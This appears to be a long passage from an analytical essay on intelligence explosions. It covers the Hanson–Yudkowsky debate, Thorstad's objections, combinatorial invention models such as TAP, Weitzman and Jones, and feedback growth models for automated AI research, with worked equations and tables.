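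The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and interactive text. Engelbart had understood early which tools computers would make possible, and he had a skilled team to build them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

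Hanson explained that a few key insights are rarely enough, since most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He listed other reasons why a leader's gains usually spread. Firms buy inputs from one another, so a winner's success benefits its suppliers. Rivals learn what the leader is doing and copy it, and shared standards make copying easier. He thought this spread of gains had become more important over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the leaders and everyone else.

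Engelbart's project is a single case, and because it lost its funding, it is a poor test of how far a well-supported team could have gone. Hanson's general point is that even a strong feedback loop gives one firm little advantage if most of the steps depend on other people's work, and that point does not rest on Engelbart's case.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky replied with a list of mechanisms that can turn steady effort into a sudden result. One is the cascade, in which one development makes a different one possible. He suggested that modelling other minds helped early humans to model their own, which supported language, which led to politics and made cleverness more valuable. Farming likewise led to trade, debt records and writing, and its surpluses supported specialists. Humans could far surpass chimpanzees without natural selection speeding up, because each improvement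 made another possible. Yudkowsky admitted that the order of events in human evolution was guesswork and that cascades are very hard to predict. Hanson doubted that writing was the main cause of faster growth after farming. He thought specialisation was a more promising candidate, but still found it hard to see as the cause.

A cycle is a more regular process, in which the output of each round feeds another round of the same kind. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. When k was below 1, the radiation rose after each adjustment and then levelled off. On 2 December 1942 Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron intensity began to double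 every two minutes.

This growth is exponential, so it is self-reinforcing only in the weak sense. The discontinuity is the change from a reaction that dies away to one that sustains itself, and a small adjustment caused it. Inventions don't repeat as exactly as fissions do, since nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over. Yudkowsky thought one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average.

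Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. He considered the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, a rough biological counterpart because it could make far more kinds of protein than cells needed when it evolved. An insight can produce a jump, but it doesn't easily form a cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. Hanson agreed that insights matter but expected a few to be broad and a great many to be narrow, which makes it risky to count on a series of large ones.

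Recursion means that a process improves its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated it mainly with programs that fall short of it. An optimising compiler translates a program into machine code that runs faster, and it can also compile itself. If the new compiler is 20 per cent faster, it may have time to find a few more savings, which raise the total speed gain to 24 per cent, then 24.8, but never more than 25.

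Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, went further. It followed rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Eurisko became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped producing enough new ones, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight. The program could change its own rules, but this did little good because it couldn't tell which changes were worth making.

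Yudkowsky illustrated successful recursion with an imaginary computer mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click. He argued that changes to the brain's own workings would have wider effects than changes to what a person knows, because everything else a person does depends on those workings. Hanson asked why only changes to minds should count as recursive, since many innovations widen the range of things that people can improve. He observed that such innovations are common, but changes in the growth rate are very rare.

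### Why Engelbart's tools fell short

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, arguing that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but it can't come up with a good argument. If typing and retyping make up only a tenth as much of the work of writing as Engelbart assumed, an expected 20 per cent gain shrinks to 2 per cent. Only the part of that gain that helps people design better computers can contribute to the next round of improvement.

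Engelbart's team also made only a small part of the technology it used. If a group creates 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work adds only half a per cent to the total. A firm in that position gains more from selling its tools than from keeping them to itself. Yudkowsky thought this would change if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work done outside the firm.

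Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore agreed that Engelbart's team could not get far ahead of outsiders because it relied too heavily on their work. They disagreed about whether an AI could do enough of that work itself. Yudkowsky's percentages were illustrations, and Hanson challenged one of them, asking whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950.

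### How their side predictions turned out

The debate also contains forecasts about how AI would develop. Later readers have found many of them hard to score because neither man wrote them to be scored, but the outcomes of some now look fairly clear.

| Subject | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of facts | A promising approach | A waste of Lenat's time | Yudkowsky was right: leading AI systems learned from data and did not need Cyc |
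| Computer copies of human brains | Slightly more likely to come before hand-coded AI | Likely to come after AI | AI moved ahead, which favours Yudkowsky |
| Sharing advances between AI systems | Designs would converge and sharing would get easier | Different designs would keep most gains local | Hanson was right: most developers adopted neural networks, and improvements spread widely |
| Computing power | A main source of progress | Much less important than better algorithms | Hanson was closer: progress since 2012 has relied on enormous increases in computing |
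| Accumulated human knowledge | Essential | Mostly dispensable with a good design | Mixed: a 2017 program mastered Go without human games, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing |

The results on sharing and computing power matter most for the original dispute. If advances spread easily, a project has trouble keeping its lead, and if progress takes huge amounts of hardware, a program in a basement can't overtake the world overnight. Both results favour Hanson's view that gains spread through an economy. But they come from a period when people did most of the work of improving AI, and Yudkowsky's central claim is about what happens when machines do most of it.

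### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions the assumption that their intelligence would then grow quickly, and for long enough to increase by several orders of magnitude. He first argues that a claim this unusual has a low prior probability, so its defenders need strong evidence, not just a possible scenario. Defenders can claim less, as Chalmers did when he allowed for decades of growth and a limited number of steps. They can also cite precedents in the earlier changes in economic growth that Hanson counted. These precedents reduce the evidence needed, but three cases in all of human history still leave the prior probability low.

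Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Economists have measured this pattern in fields from drug discovery to chip-making. Artificial researchers might cope better than people with a growing body of knowledge, but he argues that they would still face the difficulty because it lies in the problem itself. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a large one.

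A formula that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplies the natural reply:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad argues that recalcitrance rises. But design effort also rises in a self-improving system, because each success produces better designers. Growth slows only if recalcitrance rises faster than design effort, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already allow for falling research productivity.

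He is more persuasive against Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests that researchers might simplify the first emulated brain so that it runs faster, or train a system on the whole Library of Congress after it has learned from a small database. Both improvements are plausible, but neither is evidence that large gains would continue, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns.

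Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but could not speed up the rest, the program would become only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. One reply is that bottlenecks attract effort, as the lagging components in Hughes's electrical systems did. If engineers shrink the remaining part of the program from a tenth of the original running time to a hundredth, the possible speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred. This reply works better for software than for factories, which take time to build however clever their designers are.

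Growth also runs into physical limits. More transistors in the same space need more energy and give off more heat, chip plants cost billions of dollars, and Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers had already accepted that physics rules out endless growth, but he argued that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond it before reaching them. His argument is a good answer to the claim that limits prevent superintelligence, but a weaker one to Thorstad's further point that growth slows well before the final limit, while people look for new materials and methods.

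Thorstad's last objection is that capability rises more slowly than the inputs behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

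The reply here depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo system, which rates chess and Go players, every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure on which capability grows exponentially, and these odds are one, but this does little to support their case. The loop depends on how much a more capable machine contributes to building the next one, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure that.

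### The size of the returns

Most of these disagreements depend on quantities that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. In Yudkowsky's compiler example, the quantity is the fraction of its gain that each round passes on to the next. If the first gain is 20 per cent and each round passes on a fifth of its gain, the total is 25 per cent. If each round passes on nine-tenths, the total is 200 per cent, and if it passes on all of its gain, the total has no limit. "Better machines design better machines" is true in all three cases, so that claim is not enough to predict the total gain.

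In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky later recast the intelligence explosion as a question about the growth rates that come from reinvesting cognitive work, and he called the last chapter "An Open Problem". Answering the question would require estimates of how much each advance helps produce the next, how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and how much of the work still depends on people or slow physical processes.

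## Models of invention by combination

Counting the combinations that each advance makes possible is one way to estimate how much it helps produce the next. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who introduced autocatalytic sets, used the term "adjacent possible" for everything that does not exist yet but could arise in one step from what already exists. An aeroplane combines a glider with an internal combustion engine, so it joined the adjacent possible once both existed. Each new item can combine with all the old ones, which enlarges the adjacent possible again.

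Arthur described this kind of growth in words. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) turned it into a model of the Industrial Revolution. They argued that the takeoff needed no special cause, such as a change in English institutions or culture. On their account, people had been modifying and combining goods by the same rule since they first made tools out of several parts, about 300,000 years ago, and that rule was bound to produce a very long period of little change followed by explosive growth.

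### The equation term by term

The rule is one of the TAP equations, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. Let M(t) be the number of distinct kinds of item at time t. With the allowance for lost items that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, include, the stock one step later is

M(t+1) = M(t) − μM(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

- μ is the share of existing items that people lose or abandon in each step.
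- C(M, i) is the number of different groups of i items that one can pick from M. Ten items give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.
- αᵢ is the chance that any one group of i items yields a new item during the step. It usually falls as i rises, because it is harder to make many things work together.
- Σ adds up the results for every group size. Some versions start at i = 1, which covers modifications of a single item, and others start with pairs.

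The equation counts kinds of item and ignores how useful they are, so a better needle adds as much as a space station. It also lets the same group of items yield something new at every step. Cortês and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition, assuming that every combination succeeds. Starting from two items, the ordinary equation gives 2, 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸. Without the repeats it gives 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷, so the explosive growth does not depend on the repeats.

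### A worked case

Suppose that nothing is lost and that a group of i items succeeds with probability 0.1 to the power i. With ten items, modifications of single items contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1 new item. Pairs contribute 45 × 0.01 = 0.45, groups of three contribute 0.12, and all the larger groups together add about 0.02. The total is 1.59. The binomial theorem gives the same total directly as 1.1¹⁰ − 1, and for any stock M the rule becomes

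M(t+1) = M(t) + 1.1^M(t) − 1

| Step | Items | Multiple of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | |
| 1 | 11.6 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25.7 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 36.3 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 67.1 | 1.85 |
| 8 | 666 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

The growth rate rises at every step even though the rule stays the same, so this is self-reinforcement in the strong sense. Each new item multiplies 1.1^M by 1.1, so about seven new items double the rate at which items arrive. The first seven arrivals take between three and four steps, but 31 items arrive in the seventh step and about 600 in the eighth.

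The length of the flat stretch depends on the chance of success. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which new items arrive at random. Starting from ten items, with 0.01 in place of 0.1, they calculated that the explosion comes after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12. Their simulations, which allowed groups of at most four items to keep the numbers manageable, took about 250 steps. This limit made little difference to the waiting time because small groups produce most of the new items while the stock is small. It matters much more near the end. In the worked case, with 67 items, groups of six contribute more than any other size, and groups of up to four supply only about a quarter of the new items.

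### Why only the continuous version reaches infinity

A finite stock contains a finite number of groups, so each step of the equation can add only a finite number of items, however large. In a continuous version, an item starts combining as soon as it appears. Cortês and colleagues show that infinitely many items then arrive in a finite time if every group has the same chance of success. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can take another item's place in any of the old ones, so each wait for a new item is at most half as long as the one before.

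In the worked case, the continuous version reaches infinity at about step 5.1. At step 5 it has only 48 items, and the stepwise version has 26. Which version is more realistic depends on how long one trip round the loop takes, called the generation time. If people need a minimum time to build and try out an invention before they can use it in another, the waits cannot shrink forever and there is no finite-time singularity.

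In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) therefore regard such singularities as products of the continuous approximation, since real systems are discrete and finite. They are right about the mathematics, but the practical difference is small, because no economy could grow as far as either version predicts. Four steps after the continuous version breaks down, the stepwise version has more than 10²⁷ kinds of item, and one step later that number has more than 10²⁶ digits.

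### Losing old items and running short of resources

New technologies can displace old ones, as cars displaced most carriages and harness shops. Losing a fixed percentage of the stock at each step moves the threshold for takeoff but does not create a level at which the stock can settle. In the worked case, ten items produce 1.59 new ones per step, or 16 per cent of the stock. If people lose 20 per cent of items per step, the stock shrinks, which leaves fewer combinations, and it keeps shrinking to nothing. If they lose 10 per cent, the stock grows, and the same rate of loss matters less as it does.

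Steel and colleagues proved that, in the version with chance, the stock is certain either to explode or to die out, and that the expected time until one of these happens is finite. Of their ten simulations with a loss rate of 0.01, seven exploded and three died out. A run could still do either until it had around 100 items, after which it exploded very quickly.

Losses can delay a takeoff for long only if they almost exactly balance the gains. In one example from Cortês and colleagues, the explosion comes after 85 steps without losses, and the critical loss rate is 0.005. A loss rate of 0.004 delays the explosion to step 167, and even a rate of 0.004999 delays it only to step 686. A technology that stays at the same level for thousands of generations therefore fits TAP only if the chance of success is tiny or losses and gains are extremely close to equal.

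Scarce resources have a larger effect than losses. In *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, Andrecut (2023) criticised the equation for assuming unlimited resources for invention and production, and wrote a version in which making items uses up a renewable resource and the stock has a ceiling. When the resource renews quickly, the stock takes off and stays high. At half that renewal rate, the stock rises until it has depleted the resource, falls while the resource recovers, and rises again. When renewal is slower still, production collapses after a short burst. All three results come from the same rule of combination, so that rule alone doesn't determine whether a takeoff lasts.

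### One equation, several curves

These models can produce quite different histories. If modifications of single items are common and combinations are very rare, early growth is steadily exponential instead of flat. Cortês and colleagues ran a case in which modifications of single items added 1 per cent per step and any larger group had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new item. Growth was exponential for about 200 steps, then exploded at around 17 items with essentially no warning. TAP is therefore compatible with both a long record of steady growth and a record of acceleration, which makes it hard to refute with growth curves.

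Bellina and colleagues used this flexibility to choose a different form of the equation for each of several data sets, and they derived the curve that each form produces.

| Data | What combines | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones in the history of life and society | Groups of every size | The rate of new milestones follows a hyperbola |
| World population | Pairs of people | Population itself follows a hyperbola |
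| World output | Output with population | A steeper hyperbola |
| US patents | Technology codes, in groups of every size | Exponential, with no singularity |

If the number of milestones M grows at a rate r proportional to e^(βM), then r grows at the rate βr², which makes r a hyperbolic function of time. This derivation links two separate literatures, one that fits hyperbolas to history and one that models combination. It also shows that similar curves can come from different processes. The hyperbola for population describes a total, while the one for milestones describes a rate, though other writers had treated both as signs of one mechanism.

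In the patent case, the codes that classify technologies are the ingredients and the patents are the products. The number of codes rose roughly linearly until 1980, so the number of patents rose exponentially. This model has no feedback loop, because new patents do not create new codes. Combination is explosive only if its products are added to the stock of ingredients fast enough.

The forms are less convincing as explanations. The population rule makes births proportional to the number of possible pairs, so births per person double whenever the population doubles. Bellina and colleagues leave out deaths and all external limits, so they accept that their models cannot predict a slowdown. They also warn against reading much into the fitted final dates. A forecaster in Charlemagne's time would have put the population singularity 300 years ahead, and one in Napoleon's time would have put it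 30 years ahead.

### Weitzman: the capacity to test ideas

TAP assumes that every group of items has a chance to produce something new at every step, and that trying uses no resources. In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), new ideas also come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones, but turning a possible idea into a usable one takes resources. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to develop ideas, more than any shortage of possible ones.

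In the worked case, ten items form 1,023 groups, of which about one in 640 succeeds per step. If people can test only 1,023 groups per step, however many exist, and the same share succeeds, the stock grows by 1.6 items per step. It reaches 24 items at step 9, instead of 3.8 × 10²⁷ without this limit. Those 24 items could form over 16 million groups, nearly all of which go untested.

Testing capacity can grow, since a richer economy can pay for more of it. When a constant share of output goes to research, Weitzman's model settles into steady long-run growth, which is self-reinforcing only in the weak sense that it compounds. The growth rate would keep rising only if new ideas made testing cheaper, and the rapid increase in the number of combinations does not do this.

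### Jones: many recipes, slow improvement

The economist Charles Jones found a different reason why combination need not run away, which applies even when testing is no obstacle. In the model of Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, an idea is a recipe, and people use only the best recipe they have found. The question is then how fast the best one improves as the number of recipes grows. The main result takes four steps:

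1. After K independent trials, the next one has a chance of roughly 1/K of beating the best so far, because any of the trials could equally well have been the best.
2. Suppose the chance that a recipe has a quality above z is e^(−z). Very good recipes are then possible but rapidly become rare.
3. If Z is the quality of the best recipe so far, e^(−Z) ≈ 1/K, so Z ≈ ln K.
4. Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or out of it, so K = 2^N and Z ≈ N × ln 2, or about 0.69N.

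| Ingredients | Recipes | Approximate quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

Going from 10 to 40 ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about a billion but the quality of the best one by only four, because quality rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant rate, so does productivity. In Jones's full model, long-run growth in the number of ingredients comes from growth in the number of researchers, so combining ingredients does not remove the need for more people.

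The result depends on the assumption in step 2 about how quickly excellent recipes become rare. Jones worked out what happens under other assumptions when the number of ingredients grows at a constant rate g.

| Distribution of recipe quality | How the best of K recipes grows | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (excellence becomes rare extremely fast) | log(log K) | Equal amounts each period, so the growth rate falls towards zero |
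| Normal | √(log K) | g/2 |
| Exponential, as in step 2 | log K | g |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto (very large successes are fairly common) | A power of K | Faster still |

Combination can therefore produce anything from fading growth to rapid acceleration, depending on the rare recipes that are far better than the rest. Nobody can observe the quality of untried recipes. Jones favours the case in the middle of the table, partly because it implies that counts of patents and academic papers rise over time, as they have. This evidence is indirect, since patent law and publishing habits have also changed. Even in the last two rows, the quality of the best recipe stays finite at every date, because better recipes do not speed up the supply of ingredients in this model.

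Jones's assumption about testing is generous, because adding one ingredient to 40 gives researchers over a trillion new recipes to judge. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, as the economist George Akerlof implied when he compared them to chicken ice cream, and that chess grandmasters sort through enormous numbers of lines in the same way. This is plausible for absurd combinations but less so for drugs or alloys, where a failure can look promising until someone tests it. If Weitzman is right that testing is the bottleneck, growth in Jones's model is slower. If the number of trials grows only exponentially, the best recipe drawn from the distribution in step 2 improves by the same amount each period, so its growth rate tends to zero.

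Jones's model also differs from TAP in the value it gives an extra item. Koppl and colleagues multiply output by the number of kinds of goods, so doubling the number of kinds doubles the output from the same labour and capital. Jones counts a new item only if it improves on the best existing one. Some real inventions add a new kind of good, and others compete with existing ones. The first anaesthetic was valuable without having to be better than goods of other kinds, such as ploughs, while the thousandth hammer design adds very little. TAP's explosion in variety would bring an explosion in output only if most new items were more like the anaesthetic than the hammer.

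### How well TAP fits the history of tools

Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work*, claims that TAP roughly describes 2.5 million years of technology, the evolution of life and the chemistry of the universe. For technology, Steel and colleagues offer rough numbers and claim only a qualitative fit. They estimate that there were a dozen or so kinds of stone tool about 2.6 million years ago, perhaps several hundred by Cro-Magnon times, perhaps thousands of tools in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and billions of kinds of goods today.

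If these numbers stand for 12, 300, 3,000 and 3 billion, and the second is dated to 30,000 years ago, the average doubling time falls from about 550,000 years to 7,500 and then to 250. This growth is super-exponential, but the simplest TAP equation does not fit it. If the two constants in the continuous version of the worked case are set so that it passes through the first two points and reaches infinity today, it goes from 3,000 items to infinity in less than a second. The actual rise from thousands to billions took 5,000 years. A rule that combines only pairs fits better. If it is set to give 3,000 items 5,000 years ago and infinity today, it gives 300 items about 50,000 years ago and 12 items 1.25 million years ago. However, it reaches 3 billion items only two days before it reaches infinity.

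One can fix such misfits by changing the group sizes or the chances of success, but each fix leaves less evidence for testing the model. Cortês and colleagues themselves call TAP "a family of equations" that one can tune to the circumstances. The early counts are also guesses, and a "kind" means something different in a list of stone tools than in a list of modern products.

Koppl and colleagues had better data, namely estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015. Their model has nine parameters and takes the history of population as given. They took some parameter values from the economics literature and chose others to give a reasonable fit, so the date of the takeoff is not a prediction. Steel and colleagues also concede that an ordinary model without combination could produce the same curve if the rate of invention had been low and constant, then risen over a century or two for outside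 reasons such as mass production and better transport. The rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution propose roughly this.

The model also does not make those rival explanations unnecessary. In the continuous version, the waiting time before the takeoff is inversely proportional to the overall chance of success. If tinkering of this kind began 300,000 years ago, a chance only 1 per cent lower throughout would have delayed the takeoff by about 3,000 years. Koppl and colleagues mention that rulers who seize inventors' gains would lower this chance, but they treat this as a complication that leaves the main story intact. A takeoff does remain certain in the model, but historians ask why it came when and where it did, and small differences in institutions would matter a great deal to the answer.

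TAP shows that an unchanging rule can produce a long period of little change and then a sudden rise, so a sudden rise doesn't prove that something changed just before it. Stronger support for TAP would have to come from predictions about which inventions descend from which. Steel and colleagues began by counting the descendants of each item in a simulated run. Most items had few descendants and a handful had very many, in a pattern close to a power law, although its slope changed with the parameters. They left the comparison with patent records for later work.

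## Growth models: when feedback compounds and when it fades

Growth explodes in TAP because each new item multiplies the number of possible combinations. Growth models leave out the combinations and start from a single number for how much faster a technology improves when there is more of it, so they directly model the strong form of self-reinforcement, a rising growth rate. In these models, a discontinuity is either a change of growth regime or a finite-time singularity.

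### One technology

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys. The simplest model with feedback is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is how much A rises per year, and k scales that amount. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that when A is 1 per cent higher, the yearly rise is about r per cent larger. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(r−1), which behaves in one of three ways.

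- **r below 1:** the growth rate falls as A rises, so progress continues but fades in relative terms.
- **r equal to 1:** the growth rate stays at k, and growth is exponential.
- **r above 1:** the growth rate rises with A, and growth is super-exponential.

The full curve follows from A^(1−r), which changes at the constant rate (1−r)k. When r is below 1, A^(1−r) rises forever. When r is above 1 and A starts at 1, A^(1−r) falls linearly from 1 to zero in 1/((r−1)k) years. Because the exponent is negative, A^(1−r) can be zero only if A is infinite, so A has a finite-time singularity at that point. The table uses k = 0.1 and starts A at 1.

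| r | Year 9 | Year 50 | Year 90 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 6 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 12 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 2.5 | 148 | 8,100 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 1,024 | 10 billion | Year 100 |
| 2 | 10 | | | Year 10 |

After nine years, the rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 4 per cent, although only the 1.1 row reaches infinity in finite time. Growth doesn't have to follow the power law exactly to do this. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the fact that any process growing at least as fast as the equation with r above 1 must reach infinity no later than the equation does.

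Sandberg describes an argument that only r = 1 is plausible. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and if r is below 1, the curve falls to zero at some past date. He replies, as he does about singularities in general, that a model need not hold for all time. By the same reasoning, a good fit with r above 1 over some decades would not show that r stays above 1.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

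The power law doesn't specify who does the research. In 1995 Charles Jones, whose model of recipes came up earlier, proposed an equation that does:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling research output takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, so the growth rate halves each time technology doubles.

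With a fixed number of researchers, L, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of technology fades. It can hold steady only if L keeps rising. If L grows at rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/β, where the extra research effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and 4 per cent more researchers each year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. This growth compounds, but it depends on outside factors, population growth or schooling, to keep adding researchers.

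The result changes if the technology can do research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the algebra in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

 If all the research labour comes from AI, then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power and A is now the efficiency with which AI turns it into research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

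dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is the power law again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of new ideas divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent when β = 0.3 and lowers it by 29 per cent when β = 1. Many writers instead use r for the ratio λ/β, but the threshold is 1 in both cases.

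The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past data. Technology settles at a growth rate of λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort, so dividing the first rate by the second gives λ/β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference and argues that limits on parallel research could delay the predicted explosion. The historical ratio may be a poor guide to what happens when the research workforce grows a thousandfold overnight, because it reflects decades of steady growth.

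Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour, in which more copies of a researcher run on the same machines without each copy becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. Its own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its intelligence, but that holds only if the extra copies can do the research.

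### Two technologies that speed each other up

Now take two technologies, X and Y, that each help to improve the other:

dX/dt = X^0.6 × Y^0.5

dY/dt = Y^0.6 × X^0.5

X and Y both start at 1. If Y is held at 1, X follows dX/dt = X^0.6. Then X^0.4 rises by 0.4 per unit of time, so X = (1 + 0.4t)^2.5. The same holds for Y if X is held at 1. Each technology alone has r = 0.6, so its proportional growth rate falls over time.

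When X and Y are both free to grow, they stay equal by symmetry. Substituting X for Y gives dX/dt = X^1.1, because the exponents add up to 1.1. The solution, X = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10), diverges at t = 10.

| Time | X with Y frozen | X with Y growing alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 45 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 56 | Infinite |

By t = 5, the frozen case's growth rate has fallen to a third of its starting value, while the coupled pair's has doubled. The pair passes the parts test because its growth rate rises, while neither member's would alone. This rise can be predicted from the parts with a few lines of algebra.

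Growth diverges only if the links form a loop and the loop is strong enough. Suppose Y helps X but gets no help in return, so that Y follows the fading curve (1 + 0.4t)^2.5. X then reaches about 82 at t = 5, well above the 16 it would reach without help, but it never diverges. If the links run both ways but each has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the exponents add up to 0.9 and X = (1 + 0.1t)^10. X reaches 58 at t = 5, but its growth rate falls throughout, so two technologies can help each other a great deal without any lasting acceleration.

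The easiest way to handle unequal links is to follow a gain round the loop. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in Y raises the growth rate of X by 0.5 per cent. X can then rise by 1.25 per cent before its own diminishing returns, which have a strength of 0.4, cancel the benefit. Going back from X to Y multiplies the gain by another 1.25, making it 1.56 per cent after a full loop. Growth accelerates only if this result exceeds 1 per cent. With the same diminishing returns, exponents of 0.9 in one direction and 0.2 in the other give 1.125 per cent, which is just enough, but 0.5 and 0.2 give only 0.625 per cent.

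Sandberg reviews an economic model with the same property, in which capital helps produce knowledge and knowledge raises the output that pays for more capital. With a fixed population, growth can explode if the exponents of knowledge and capital in research add up to more than 1, even when neither could cause an explosion alone. Michael Kremer's model of population growth links people and technology in a similar way.

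### Adding up the loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for when feedback makes growth accelerate. They draw an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce and label the arrow with an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, the growth rate rises as the technology advances, even with every outside input fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

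Their basic AI model has two loops. Better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also raise the capability of AI systems that help with the search. Suppose a 1 per cent better algorithm speeds up further improvement by 0.5 per cent directly and raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up improvement by 0.4 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82, which is below 1, so growth fades. If the 0.4 rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and growth accelerates. These numbers are illustrative. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts AI below the threshold of 1 at present.

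Simple addition works when only one quantity accumulates. In the example of X and Y, both accumulate, and the sum 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 doesn't reflect the acceleration. This case requires a table of elasticities.

| | If X is 1% higher | If Y is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| X improves faster by | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Y improves faster by | 0.5% | 0.6% |

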